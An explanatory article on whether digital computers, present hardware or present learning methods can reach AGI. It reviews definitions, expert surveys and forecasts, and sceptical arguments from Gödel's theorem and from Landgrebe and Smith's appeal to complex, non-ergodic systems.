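# Whether Existing Computers Can Reach Artificial General Intelligence: Expert Disagreement and Its Effect on Forecasts

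## What counts as AGI and as an existing computing paradigm

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that does most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. A chess program or a system that reads X-rays does only one job, whereas an AGI would do the work of radiologists, accountants and programmers. Experts disagree about whether anyone can build such a machine with existing computing, partly because "existing" has several meanings. It can refer to digital computation as such, to the chips and power supplies that AI companies now have, or to the methods they now use to train their models. A philosopher who holds that no digital computer could be generally intelligent and an engineer who expects the chips to stay too expensive are both sceptics about AGI, but the engineer may well believe that a digital computer could be generally intelligent.

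### Definitions of AGI

The definition above follows Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. OpenAI's charter defines AGI similarly, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a little stricter because the system must both outperform people and work largely without direction.

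*Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares definitions from other companies. Microsoft defines AGI as AI that matches human performance at all tasks, while Google defines it as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. A machine that can write software, legal briefs and research papers but cannot wire a house would meet Google's definition and not Microsoft's. Whether it would meet OpenAI's is unclear, because that depends on how much of the value of work is attributed to manual jobs.

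Some researchers deliberately leave out physical work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) compares machines with a well-educated adult on core mental abilities such as reasoning and memory. It excludes motor skills and economic measures because its subject is the mind, not the labour market. It scores machines as a percentage, giving 27% to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 57% to its 2025 successor, GPT-5.

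The best-known surveys of AI researchers use broader definitions that cover almost all human work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) uses two targets, both dating from the first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work where being human is essential, such as sitting on a jury, and both come with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

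The researchers who answered in 2023 gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 but of full automation only by 2116, even though machines that can do every task would seem able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not claim to know its cause. They suggest that respondents may think of physical manipulation when they picture an occupation but not when they picture a task, or may have read adoption into the question about occupations despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues make that second mistake when they describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which the survey's wording rules out. They also use the name HLMI for an older and much lower bar from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom: machines that carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Comparing two HLMI dates therefore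 requires checking that they use the same definition.

The words "more cheaply" make the survey's definition of HLMI depend on price as well as ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper that scores rival definitions against common criteria, grants that economic definitions measure what society cares about, but objects that they mix a claim about capability with the economics of deployment. For example, a machine that could do everything a lawyer does at ten times the fee would count towards AGI if only ability mattered, but it would not count towards HLMI until its price fell below the lawyer's. So "possible but too expensive" means, on the survey's definition, that the target has not arrived, and on a definition by ability, that it has arrived but few people can use it.

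Forecast dates also depend on which stage the forecaster means. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; it spreads into widely used products; and it has measurable effects on jobs, productivity or security. Strictly speaking, an arrival forecast covers only the first stage, so a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

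The definition of AGI now matters in practice because prominent people say that AGI is here. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that for him personally "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Huang had defined AGI in an earlier interview as an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. An agent could meet his definition and still fail at most jobs in the economy.

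### Digital computation

All ordinary computers manipulate discrete symbols step by step. The standard model of this is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol from a finite set, and a head that reads and writes one square at a time. It also has a finite number of internal states and a table of rules. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head and applies the rule for that symbol and its current state. The rule either halts the machine or determines what it writes, whether the head moves left or right, and which state the machine enters next.

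Turing also described a universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is written on its tape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in its 2023 revision, calls this a bare-bones logical model of almost every modern digital computer. In both, a memory holds instructions and data, and a control mechanism reads the instructions and carries them out. A phone and a supercomputer differ in speed and storage, but given enough time and memory, either could run the other's programs.

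The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything a person can calculate by what logicians call an effective method. Such a method consists of a finite number of exact instructions, gives its result in a finite number of steps, needs no equipment beyond paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity from the person following it. The thesis has no generally accepted proof, and Turing placed a closely related statement somewhere between a theorem and a definition. But logicians who defined the idea precisely in quite different ways all arrived at the same set of functions, and many take that agreement as strong evidence for the thesis.

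The Church-Turing thesis covers what a clerk working by rote can compute, though people often take it to cover every possible machine, or the brain. In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy gave the name Thesis M to the separate claim that no machine can compute anything a Turing machine can't. That claim is false if it includes machines that ignore the laws of physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Turing machine that performs each step in half the time of the one before. It would complete infinitely many steps in two "moments", so it could work out whether any given program ever halts, which no ordinary Turing machine can do for every program. Whether a machine that obeys the laws of physics could compute more than a Turing machine is a further question.

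The thesis therefore does not settle the argument about AGI. It concerns rote calculation, so it does not show that computers can do whatever brains do. The existence of uncomputable functions gives sceptics little support without evidence that people compute one of them when they work.

The thesis also doesn't limit the time or memory a computation may need, so a problem can be computable but still impractical for any real machine. For example, truth tables give an effective method for testing whether a formula of propositional logic is true in every case, but each additional variable doubles the number of rows, and twenty variables already need more than a million.

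### Present hardware

AI companies train and run their models mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images for video games. An ordinary processor handles varied operations in quick succession, whereas a GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. This suits neural networks, which mostly multiply large grids of numbers. People in the field usually measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and call the total "compute".

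A GPU keeps most of its data in memory chips beside the processor, and the data must travel to the arithmetic units before it can be processed. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned, and each takes up two bytes, for a total of 200 gigabytes. In a standard design, the hardware must read all of them to produce one fragment of a word for one user. If the memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second, each reading takes a twentieth of a second, so the model cannot produce more than twenty fragments a second, however fast the arithmetic is. Companies reduce this delay by serving many users from each reading and by splitting a model across many chips, though the chips must then exchange data.

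Moving data takes energy as well as time. In a brain, a synapse (the junction between two nerve cells) both holds the strength of a connection and applies it to the passing signal, so storage and processing happen in the same place. Some engineers want to build chips that work the same way. Separating memory from processing affects a machine's speed and energy use, but not which functions it can compute, so an argument about GPUs cannot show that AGI is impossible in principle.

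### Present learning methods

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from enormous collections of text and, often, images and sound. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, or token. The lower the probability it gave the true next token, the higher its error, called the loss. The training program then adjusts every parameter in the network slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens. The network learns rules of grammar and facts of chemistry so far as they help it predict the next token, without anyone programming them in.

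Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing software, and a person or program scores the attempt. Training then makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. This lets a model find solutions that nobody wrote down, which imitating text alone would not encourage. The method needs a usable score, and a proof is easier to score than a hiring decision.

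Scaling means giving the same basic method more compute, more data or more parameters. Researchers have found that the loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as they do this, and they call such curves scaling laws. A simple form is

L ≈ a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the compute spent on training, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If b were 0.05, ten times as much compute would cut the loss by about 11 per cent, and a further cut of 11 per cent would take another tenfold increase. Progress along such a curve is predictable, and it becomes steadily more expensive.

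Scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude, according to Sarma and colleagues, but they are still observations. In a lecture quoted by R&D World, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, compares them to Moore's law, the decades-long growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Scaling laws also predict only how well a model will guess the next token, and Sarma and colleagues say it is unclear how that relates to general intelligence.

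### Four claims that people run together

LLMs run on GPUs, which are digital machines, so a proof that no digital computer could be generally intelligent would rule out both current hardware and current learning methods. But the failure of either would not rule out digital computers. If LLMs stall, a different program might succeed on the same chips. The same training methods might also succeed on better chips if current ones prove too expensive.

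"AGI won't happen" can mean several things. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue that no digital machine could have general intelligence. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for making models run in less memory, bases his argument on the physical limits of chips and the rising cost of each improvement. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, expects human-level AI but not from LLMs. Many other researchers don't object on any of these grounds but expect AGI to take a long time.

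| Claim | Who makes it | Level | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is impossible in principle | Landgrebe and Smith | Digital computation | A digital machine that meets the definition, at any price |
| Possible but unaffordable | Dettmers | Present hardware | A machine on present chips that does the work at a price people will pay |
| Possible but not by this method | LeCun | Present learning methods | An LLM that meets the definition through further scaling and training |
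| Possible but not soon | The combined forecast for full automation of labour in Grace and colleagues | No single level; it is a claim about dates | Arrival well before the forecast date |

An expert can reject the industry's main method and still expect human-level AI fairly soon. LeCun rejects the method on which most of the industry relies, but in 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", while allowing that it could take much longer. His central guess was far earlier than 2116.

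The same argument can also support different conclusions. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) discuss the objection that current algorithms lack something essential to general intelligence, which they attribute to LeCun, Marcus and others. One can conclude from it that every digital approach will fail in a similar way, or use it to look for a digital approach that would work. The paper draws this distinction for debates about machine consciousness, but it applies equally to capability.

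### Consciousness and capability

These philosophers use "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste chocolate or scrape a knee. Capability is what a system can do. Forecasts of AGI's arrival, economic growth and employment depend on capability. For example, a hospital that replaces a radiologist with software saves the same salary whether or not the software experiences anything.

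Most arguments against conscious computers do not imply a limit on what computers can do. Campero and colleagues sort fourteen of these arguments by the aspect of a system they concern. Eleven concern how a system computes or what it is made of, such as the claim that experience requires living tissue or a particular kind of electromagnetic field. A machine could lack everything these eleven require and still give the right answers. The other three concern the relation between inputs and outputs. One of them is that consciousness requires an ability no Turing machine has. If that were true, and people needed the same ability to do their jobs, digital machines could not match them at those jobs either.

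## What surveys of experts show

Most surveys of AI experts ask either when machines will reach a certain level of ability or whether current methods are enough to reach it. Hardly any ask whether a digital computer could be generally intelligent. The answers are therefore better evidence about learning methods and dates than about Landgrebe and Smith's claim that AGI is impossible in principle.

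### Whether present methods are enough

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, 76 per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. This much-quoted figure appears in AAAI (2025), a report published in March 2025. The society's president at the time, Francesca Rossi, recruited 24 experienced researchers to write about 17 topics, and the society surveyed its wider community on the same topics. Of the 475 people who replied, 67 per cent worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

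This question is about a learning method, not about digital computers. Other answers suggest that many respondents expected a different kind of program to do better on the same machines. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 per cent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI. Symbolic AI programs, such as the solvers that engineers use to verify chip designs, apply explicit rules to symbols and run on ordinary digital computers. The panel's chapter on embodied AI, which the computer scientist Alan Mackworth chaired, also found no intrinsic obstacle so far to building robots with human-level abilities.

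A respondent who thought that no digital computer could be generally intelligent would also have answered "very unlikely". The 76 per cent may include such people, but the results don't distinguish them from respondents who think a better algorithm would be enough. A researcher who gives scaling one chance in four of succeeding could also reasonably answer "unlikely", which does not mean "impossible".

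Probably far fewer than 475 people answered the question behind the 76 per cent figure, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, 36 per cent those on the topic of the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31 per cent those on embodied AI. If a similar share chose AGI, the 76 per cent figure comes from roughly 150 to 260 people who were interested enough in the subject to choose it.

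It is also unclear what respondents counted as a current approach. The panel's chapter on reasoning described "large reasoning models" as an active area of research. These models learn to work through problems step by step using reinforcement learning. Respondents in early 2025 could have disagreed about whether they were part of the current approach or a departure from it.

In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews ran a smaller, much more recent survey of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4 per cent said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 per cent that present methods are enough, and 26.2 per cent that they might be. The sceptics' majority is narrower than in the AAAI survey, but the samples and questions differ too much to show that researchers changed their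 minds.

The same people also said when they expected AGI, which Cybernews defined as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its original training. Sixty-eight of the 103 said it already exists or will arrive within five years. Since 54 said it needs a breakthrough, at least 19 must have given both answers. Like LeCun, these people doubt that the present method is enough but don't expect a very long wait.

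### When machines will match people

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the longest series of expert surveys on when advanced AI will arrive. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions stayed nearly identical from 2016 to 2023, so the rounds are easier to compare with one another than with other surveys. Every round asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

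AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth and newest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five major conferences or in a leading journal. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

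| Date of answers | Researchers | Even odds of HLMI by | Even odds of full automation by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2016 the corresponding year for HLMI was 2061, so the forecast barely changed between 2016 and 2022. (Portfolio.hu gives 2059 for 2022, while the figures in Grace and colleagues give 2060.) It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the next fourteen months. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years at the end of 2024.

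Part of the drop in 2023 could reflect a different sample. AI Impacts notes in its summary of the results that it drew respondents from six publication venues that year, up from two. The number of respondents almost quadrupled. A change of venues is a weaker explanation for the later drop, because the 2024 round also used six venues.

The gap between the two targets has narrowed, though Portfolio.hu reports that its cause is still unclear. AI Impacts asked different people about each target, so no respondent had to reconcile a date for "every task" with a date for "every occupation". Quoting only the HLMI date leaves out the people who answered the other question. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines both sets of answers and gives a 20 per cent chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. For HLMI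 alone, respondents in 2023 gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the probability that machines would reach a milestone by a certain year, and the other half for the year in which the probability would reach a certain level. A consistent respondent would give compatible answers to both, but Sarma and colleagues report that such changes in framing can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. The trend across rounds is therefore more informative than any single date, though even the five-year move between the last two rounds is smaller than the shift that a change in wording can cause.

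A median also does not show how much respondents disagree or how uncertain each of them is. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. AI Impacts also found wide disagreement between individuals.

An older survey shows how much a forecast date depends on the target. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported median estimates of a 50% chance by 2040–2050, and a 90% chance by 2075, that machines could do most professions as well as a typical person. The newest AI Impacts date, 2042, falls in the same decade, but that survey sets a much higher bar for HLMI, so its experts expected much more of machines by then.

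### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing group of experts every month instead of recruiting a new sample every year or two. Its working paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among these experts. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier forecasts.

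The institute published the panel's first results in November 2025. According to Sarma and colleagues, the experts expected AI to have sizeable effects on society by 2040, and the median expert predicted that it would be comparable to a "technology of the century". They disagreed widely about particular scientific milestones. A quarter of them gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 per cent. (These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a prize of a million dollars.)

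These answers concern AI's effects and achievements rather than the arrival of AGI, so they provide no date to compare with those from AI Impacts. An expert could expect AI to be the technology of the century and still doubt that machines will ever do every job.

Some of the panel's questions are about what panellists will say, which is not quite the same as what will happen. Forecasters use such questions when an outcome has no agreed test, because they can still count the panel's votes.

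The institute misreported the answers to one such question, which asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most closely resembled a "rapid" scenario of AI progress. The average answer was 23 per cent, and the institute first reported this as the probability of that scenario. But panellists could give that answer because they were certain that events would be ambiguous and that 23 per cent of their colleagues would call them rapid, or because they saw a 23 per cent chance of progress so fast that everyone would agree. A critic who writes as titotal pointed out the error, and the institute then restored the original wording, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

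### Experts who answer "never"

Surveys that ask only for a date cannot count people who think AGI will never come. A few surveys have allowed that answer, with very different results. In the Cybernews survey, four of 103 people (3.9 per cent) said AGI cannot be built, according to Playtech.ro. In a 2019 survey of 32 experts, about seven (21 per cent) chose "never". AI progressed in the seven years between the two surveys, so some of the difference may be a real change of opinion. But both surveys had so few respondents that the way the organisers found them could easily account for the difference.

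"Never" also means different things in different surveys. In the Cybernews survey, it means that nobody can build AGI. Müller and Bostrom asked for the years in which the chance of HLMI would reach certain levels, including 50 and 90 per cent, and also allowed "never" as an answer. A respondent who thinks the chance will rise to 85 per cent and stay there should answer "never" at the 90 per cent level, despite thinking that HLMI will probably arrive. The "never" answers at that level therefore probably include some from people who are fairly confident that HLMI is possible.

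The combined AI Impacts forecast gives a 20 per cent chance that machines will still be unable to do all tasks or occupations in 2103. This figure does not show how many experts think AGI is impossible, because it includes the possibility that machines will succeed later.

These surveys did not ask respondents who chose "never" for their reasons. An expert might give that answer because they believe digital computers cannot reach AGI, because they expect the cost always to be too high, or because they expect governments to forbid it. Only the first reason supports Landgrebe and Smith's position. On present evidence, a minority of the experts surveyed believe AGI will never arrive, but nobody has measured how many believe a digital computer could not achieve it.

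### RAND's three groups of forecasters

Experts who give similar dates may have quite different reasons. In an April 2026 report, Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into three groups based on those reasons.

Scaling maximalists expect that more compute, small algorithmic improvements and help from AI systems in research will produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. The report's main example is Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who predicted in January 2026 that models would work at the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields within one to two years.

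Paradigm-shift advocates think AGI is plausible in the next few decades but do not expect scaling alone to reach it. Some think specific new algorithms will close the gap and predict AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s. Others expect deep learning to hit fundamental limits and put AGI in the 2050s or later. Sarma and colleagues place LeCun and Marcus in this group, with Marcus towards the sceptical end.

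Economic sceptics may accept an early date for AGI but doubt that it would change the economy quickly, because companies would have to reorganise, factories would have to build robots, and regulators and workers might resist. They expect the economic transformation in the 2040s or later.

The AAAI question separates only the first two groups. At face value, the 76 per cent who doubted scaling belong with the paradigm-shift advocates, whose dates for AGI range from the mid-2030s to beyond the 2050s. The figure is therefore compatible with AGI in ten years or in forty, and it does not show what economic sceptics believe. The sceptics Landgrebe and Smith fit none of the three groups, and neither does Dettmers, whose doubts concern chips.

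Language models drafted most of the RAND report. From October to December 2025 the researchers gave outlines to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, then revised the drafts and checked every reference. They found wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and citations of papers that did not exist. They saw no sign that such errors biased the analysis in one direction, though they acknowledge that different models may share blind spots.

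At least one mistake remains in the report. It presents Müller and Bostrom's wording about "most human professions" as the question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the survey by Grace and colleagues, who asked about every task. This error affects comparisons of forecast dates but has little effect on the three groups, which are used to sort arguments. Sarma and colleagues call the groups ideal types and do not estimate how many experts belong to each.

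### Who answers, and how well they have forecast

Survey samples may lean towards optimism or caution. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who choose a career in AI may be unusually hopeful about what the field can do. But Portfolio.hu reports that AI Impacts probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues it uses to find people to invite. Some of the companies' leaders expect AGI within one to four years. Their staff see unreleased models first, but they also have money and reputation at stake, so more answers from them would not necessarily make the combined forecast more accurate.

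When 10 per cent of people respond to a survey, they could differ from those who don't. Grace and colleagues tested for this in the 2023 survey and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes it less likely that one kind of researcher dominated the results. But within each group, researchers with strong views about AGI may still have been more willing to answer.

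The answers also go out of date quickly. The latest AI Impacts respondents replied 21 months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the AAAI answers are almost as old. By the end of 2025, scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, had already risen from about 8 per cent for OpenAI's o1 to 35 per cent for its GPT-5.2. Neither survey can show whether those researchers would give the same answers after seeing later models, and the Cybernews sample is too small to settle the question.

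Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself, as Sarma and colleagues point out, so forecasters can be tested only on nearer events. Some of those events have come early. Within months, models reached near-ceiling scores on many tests that researchers had designed to challenge them for years. The test designers underestimated the models, but this does not show that the survey respondents did too.

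Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted developments in 2025 about equally well. Those with later dates were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores next year and still disagree by decades about AGI, if one thinks that rising scores will soon lead to broader economic effects and the other doesn't.

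An older criticism is that AGI always seems to be about twenty years away. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they made the prediction. The analysis used a small collection of forecasts, and the AI Impacts surveys do not fit the pattern well. The expected wait in the latest survey, 18 years, falls within that range, but in 2016 it was 45 years, and the expected date has moved earlier.

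More discussion among experts may not bring their estimates closer together. Sarma and colleagues describe a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and specialists debated the risks of AI for months, and the two groups still disagreed substantially at the end.

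## Arguments that no digital computer could be generally intelligent

No survey has counted the experts who think a digital computer could never be generally intelligent, so the position can only be judged on its arguments. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from a theorem of logic that human mathematicians can see truths that no machine can prove. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can supply the mathematical model of a mind that a computer would need. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argue that no machine could learn human-like behaviour from examples in a feasible amount of time.

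*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts many sceptical arguments by whether they imply that a task is uncomputable, intractable or unlearnable. No program can do an uncomputable task, and every program that can do an intractable one takes far too long. A task is unlearnable if a fast program for it exists but no feasible amount of data would lead a learner to that program. For example, anyone with the key to a good cipher can decode a message quickly, but someone who sees only coded messages and their meanings may never work out the key.

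### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A formal system consists of axioms and exact rules for deriving theorems from them, so a machine can check any proof in it. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove every true statement about numbers. He showed how to construct, for any such system S, a statement G that in effect reads "S has no proof of this statement". If S proved G, G would be false. So if S proves only truths, it has no proof of G, and G is true.

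Lucas built an argument on this in a 1961 paper, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, and Penrose developed it in his book *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In outline, it runs:

1. A machine follows fixed rules, so the mathematical statements it can ever prove are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and covers arithmetic, it has a Gödel statement that the machine cannot prove.
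3. A human mathematician who studies the machine can see that this statement is true.
4. The mathematician therefore knows something that the machine cannot prove, whichever machine it is.
5. So no Turing machine, and no digital computer, has the whole of a mathematician's ability.

Campero and colleagues describe a version that uses Gödel's second theorem. Under that theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, although an insightful person can often see that it is consistent.

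Few critics dispute the first two premises. The third depends on how reliable mathematicians are. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), an essay on the blog Against Professional Philosophy, sets out three assumptions the argument needs. The first two are that the idealised mathematician never endorses a false statement of the relevant kind, and understands enough about the machine's system to trust it. The third is that the opponent names one fixed machine meant to capture all of the person's mathematics, because otherwise the opponent could keep adding each new Gödel statement as an axiom.

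Alan Turing had already replied to this line of thought in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He accepted that every particular machine has such limits, but said people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has none. People often answer questions wrongly themselves, so he saw little reason to be pleased when a machine did. He added that a person who can answer a question that one machine cannot has not surpassed all machines, since another machine may be able to answer it.

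The weakest point of the argument from Gödel's theorem is its assumption that human mathematicians are consistent. The theorem limits consistent systems, and nobody has shown that mathematicians are consistent. Even very able ones have trusted inconsistent systems. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, spent years on a system in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in 1902. Defenders can reply that they mean an ideal mathematician who corrects every mistake, but then their conclusion is about that ideal person, and a computer only has to match real people to be generally intelligent.

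Even if mathematicians are consistent, the argument has another problem. A person can show that *if* the machine's system is consistent, then G is true, but the machine can prove that too. To assert G outright, the person must also know that the system is consistent. Mathematicians have good reasons to believe that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but a system that captured everything a mathematician can do might have billions of rules, far too many for anyone to survey. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that a person might well be a Turing machine but be unable to find out which one.

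A computer also does not have to work as a flawless theorem prover. An LLM guesses, checks and makes mistakes, so its statements do not form a consistent system, and Gödel's theorem does not stop it from stating any particular truth. It will also state falsehoods, as people do. Turing made much the same point in a 1947 lecture, saying that a machine that has to be infallible cannot also be intelligent.

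Penrose accepted the argument and concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no Turing machine can imitate. He looked for this process in a future theory that would unite quantum mechanics and gravity. Guerzhoy notes that, on this view, thinking could still be a kind of computation, though one beyond any Turing machine. Evidence of such a process in the brain would be much stronger support than Gödel's theorem for the claim that digital computers are not enough for general intelligence.

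### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which first appeared in 2022. They do not claim that minds are non-physical or that computers are too slow. Their claim concerns the models that computers run:

1. A computer carries out algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
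2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. A machine could reproduce human intelligence only with an adequate model of the whole system.
5. So no computer program can have general intelligence.

In this argument, the parts of a complex system change one another, the system never settles into equilibrium, and its behaviour depends on context. Even the set of states it could be in does not stay fixed. A mechanical clock may have hundreds of parts, but it is complicated rather than complex, because explicit equations describe how it runs.

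Landgrebe and Smith express the third premise formally through ergodicity. Suppose a rule T moves a system from each state to the next without changing the overall probabilities of its states. The system is ergodic if every set of states that T maps onto itself has probability 0 or 1. In other words, one cannot divide the states into two regions, each with a real chance of containing the system, such that a system in one region never enters the other. The mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that for almost every starting state x of an ergodic system, and any measurable quantity f with a finite average,

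(1/n) × [f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] → E[f] as n grows.

The left side is the average of f over time in a single history, and E[f] is its average over all possible states. These averages are equal in an ergodic system, so watching one history for long enough gives the average over all states, but they can differ in a non-ergodic system.

In a gamble that Landgrebe and Smith take from the physicist Ole Peters, average wealth grows while the typical player loses money. Each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, depending on a fair coin toss. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so average wealth across many players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so the typical player loses about 5 per cent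 a round.

Two rounds are enough to see both effects. A player who starts with $100 ends with $225, $90, $90 or $36, each equally likely. The average is $110.25, but three of the four outcomes are losses. After a hundred rounds, the typical player has about 52 cents, while the average is more than $13,000 because a few players are extremely lucky.

The gamble is non-ergodic yet easy to model. A few lines of code can simulate it, and over many rounds the average logarithm of the growth factor approaches the logarithm of 0.949 for nearly every player. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is simple and say that this regularity does not carry over to real complex systems. If so, non-ergodicity alone does not make something impossible to model, and their argument depends mostly on the further claim that minds and societies lack enough recurring patterns.

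### From training data to the real world

Landgrebe and Smith apply ergodicity to machine learning by asking when success in training predicts success in use. A learning program minimises its average error on examples,

R̂(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

where f is the model, each x is an input, y is the right output, and ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer is. The developers care about a different number, the expected error on inputs that the model will meet later. Statistical theory connects the two if the training examples and the later inputs come from the same fixed probability distribution.

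The argument is that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so the data a model meets in use always contains something that its training data did not. If so, low training error doesn't guarantee good performance later. For example, a model trained on an airline's customer calls from 2019 would have had few examples of the questions callers asked in March 2020 about closed borders and mass cancellations.

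Engineers know this problem well, but it doesn't follow from non-ergodicity in the way the argument needs. For example, a bag might hold two coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and another that does so 10 per cent of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses only that one for ever. Across many such runs half the tosses are heads, but no single run averages half, so the process is non-ergodic. A program that has studied earlier runs can still quickly learn which coin is in use. After three heads in a row, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is the first coin. A learner has trouble only when a new situation shares no useful pattern with the old ones.

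The lack of a guarantee also does not make success impossible, and people can measure how well a model works on unfamiliar material. Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests made from constantly renewed, unseen material will show that models cannot cope with it. But they concede that models have made measurable, if more modest, progress on tests designed to keep answers out of the training data. Much of their paper criticises flawed and contaminated benchmarks, but they accept that a bad test cannot show that AGI is impossible.

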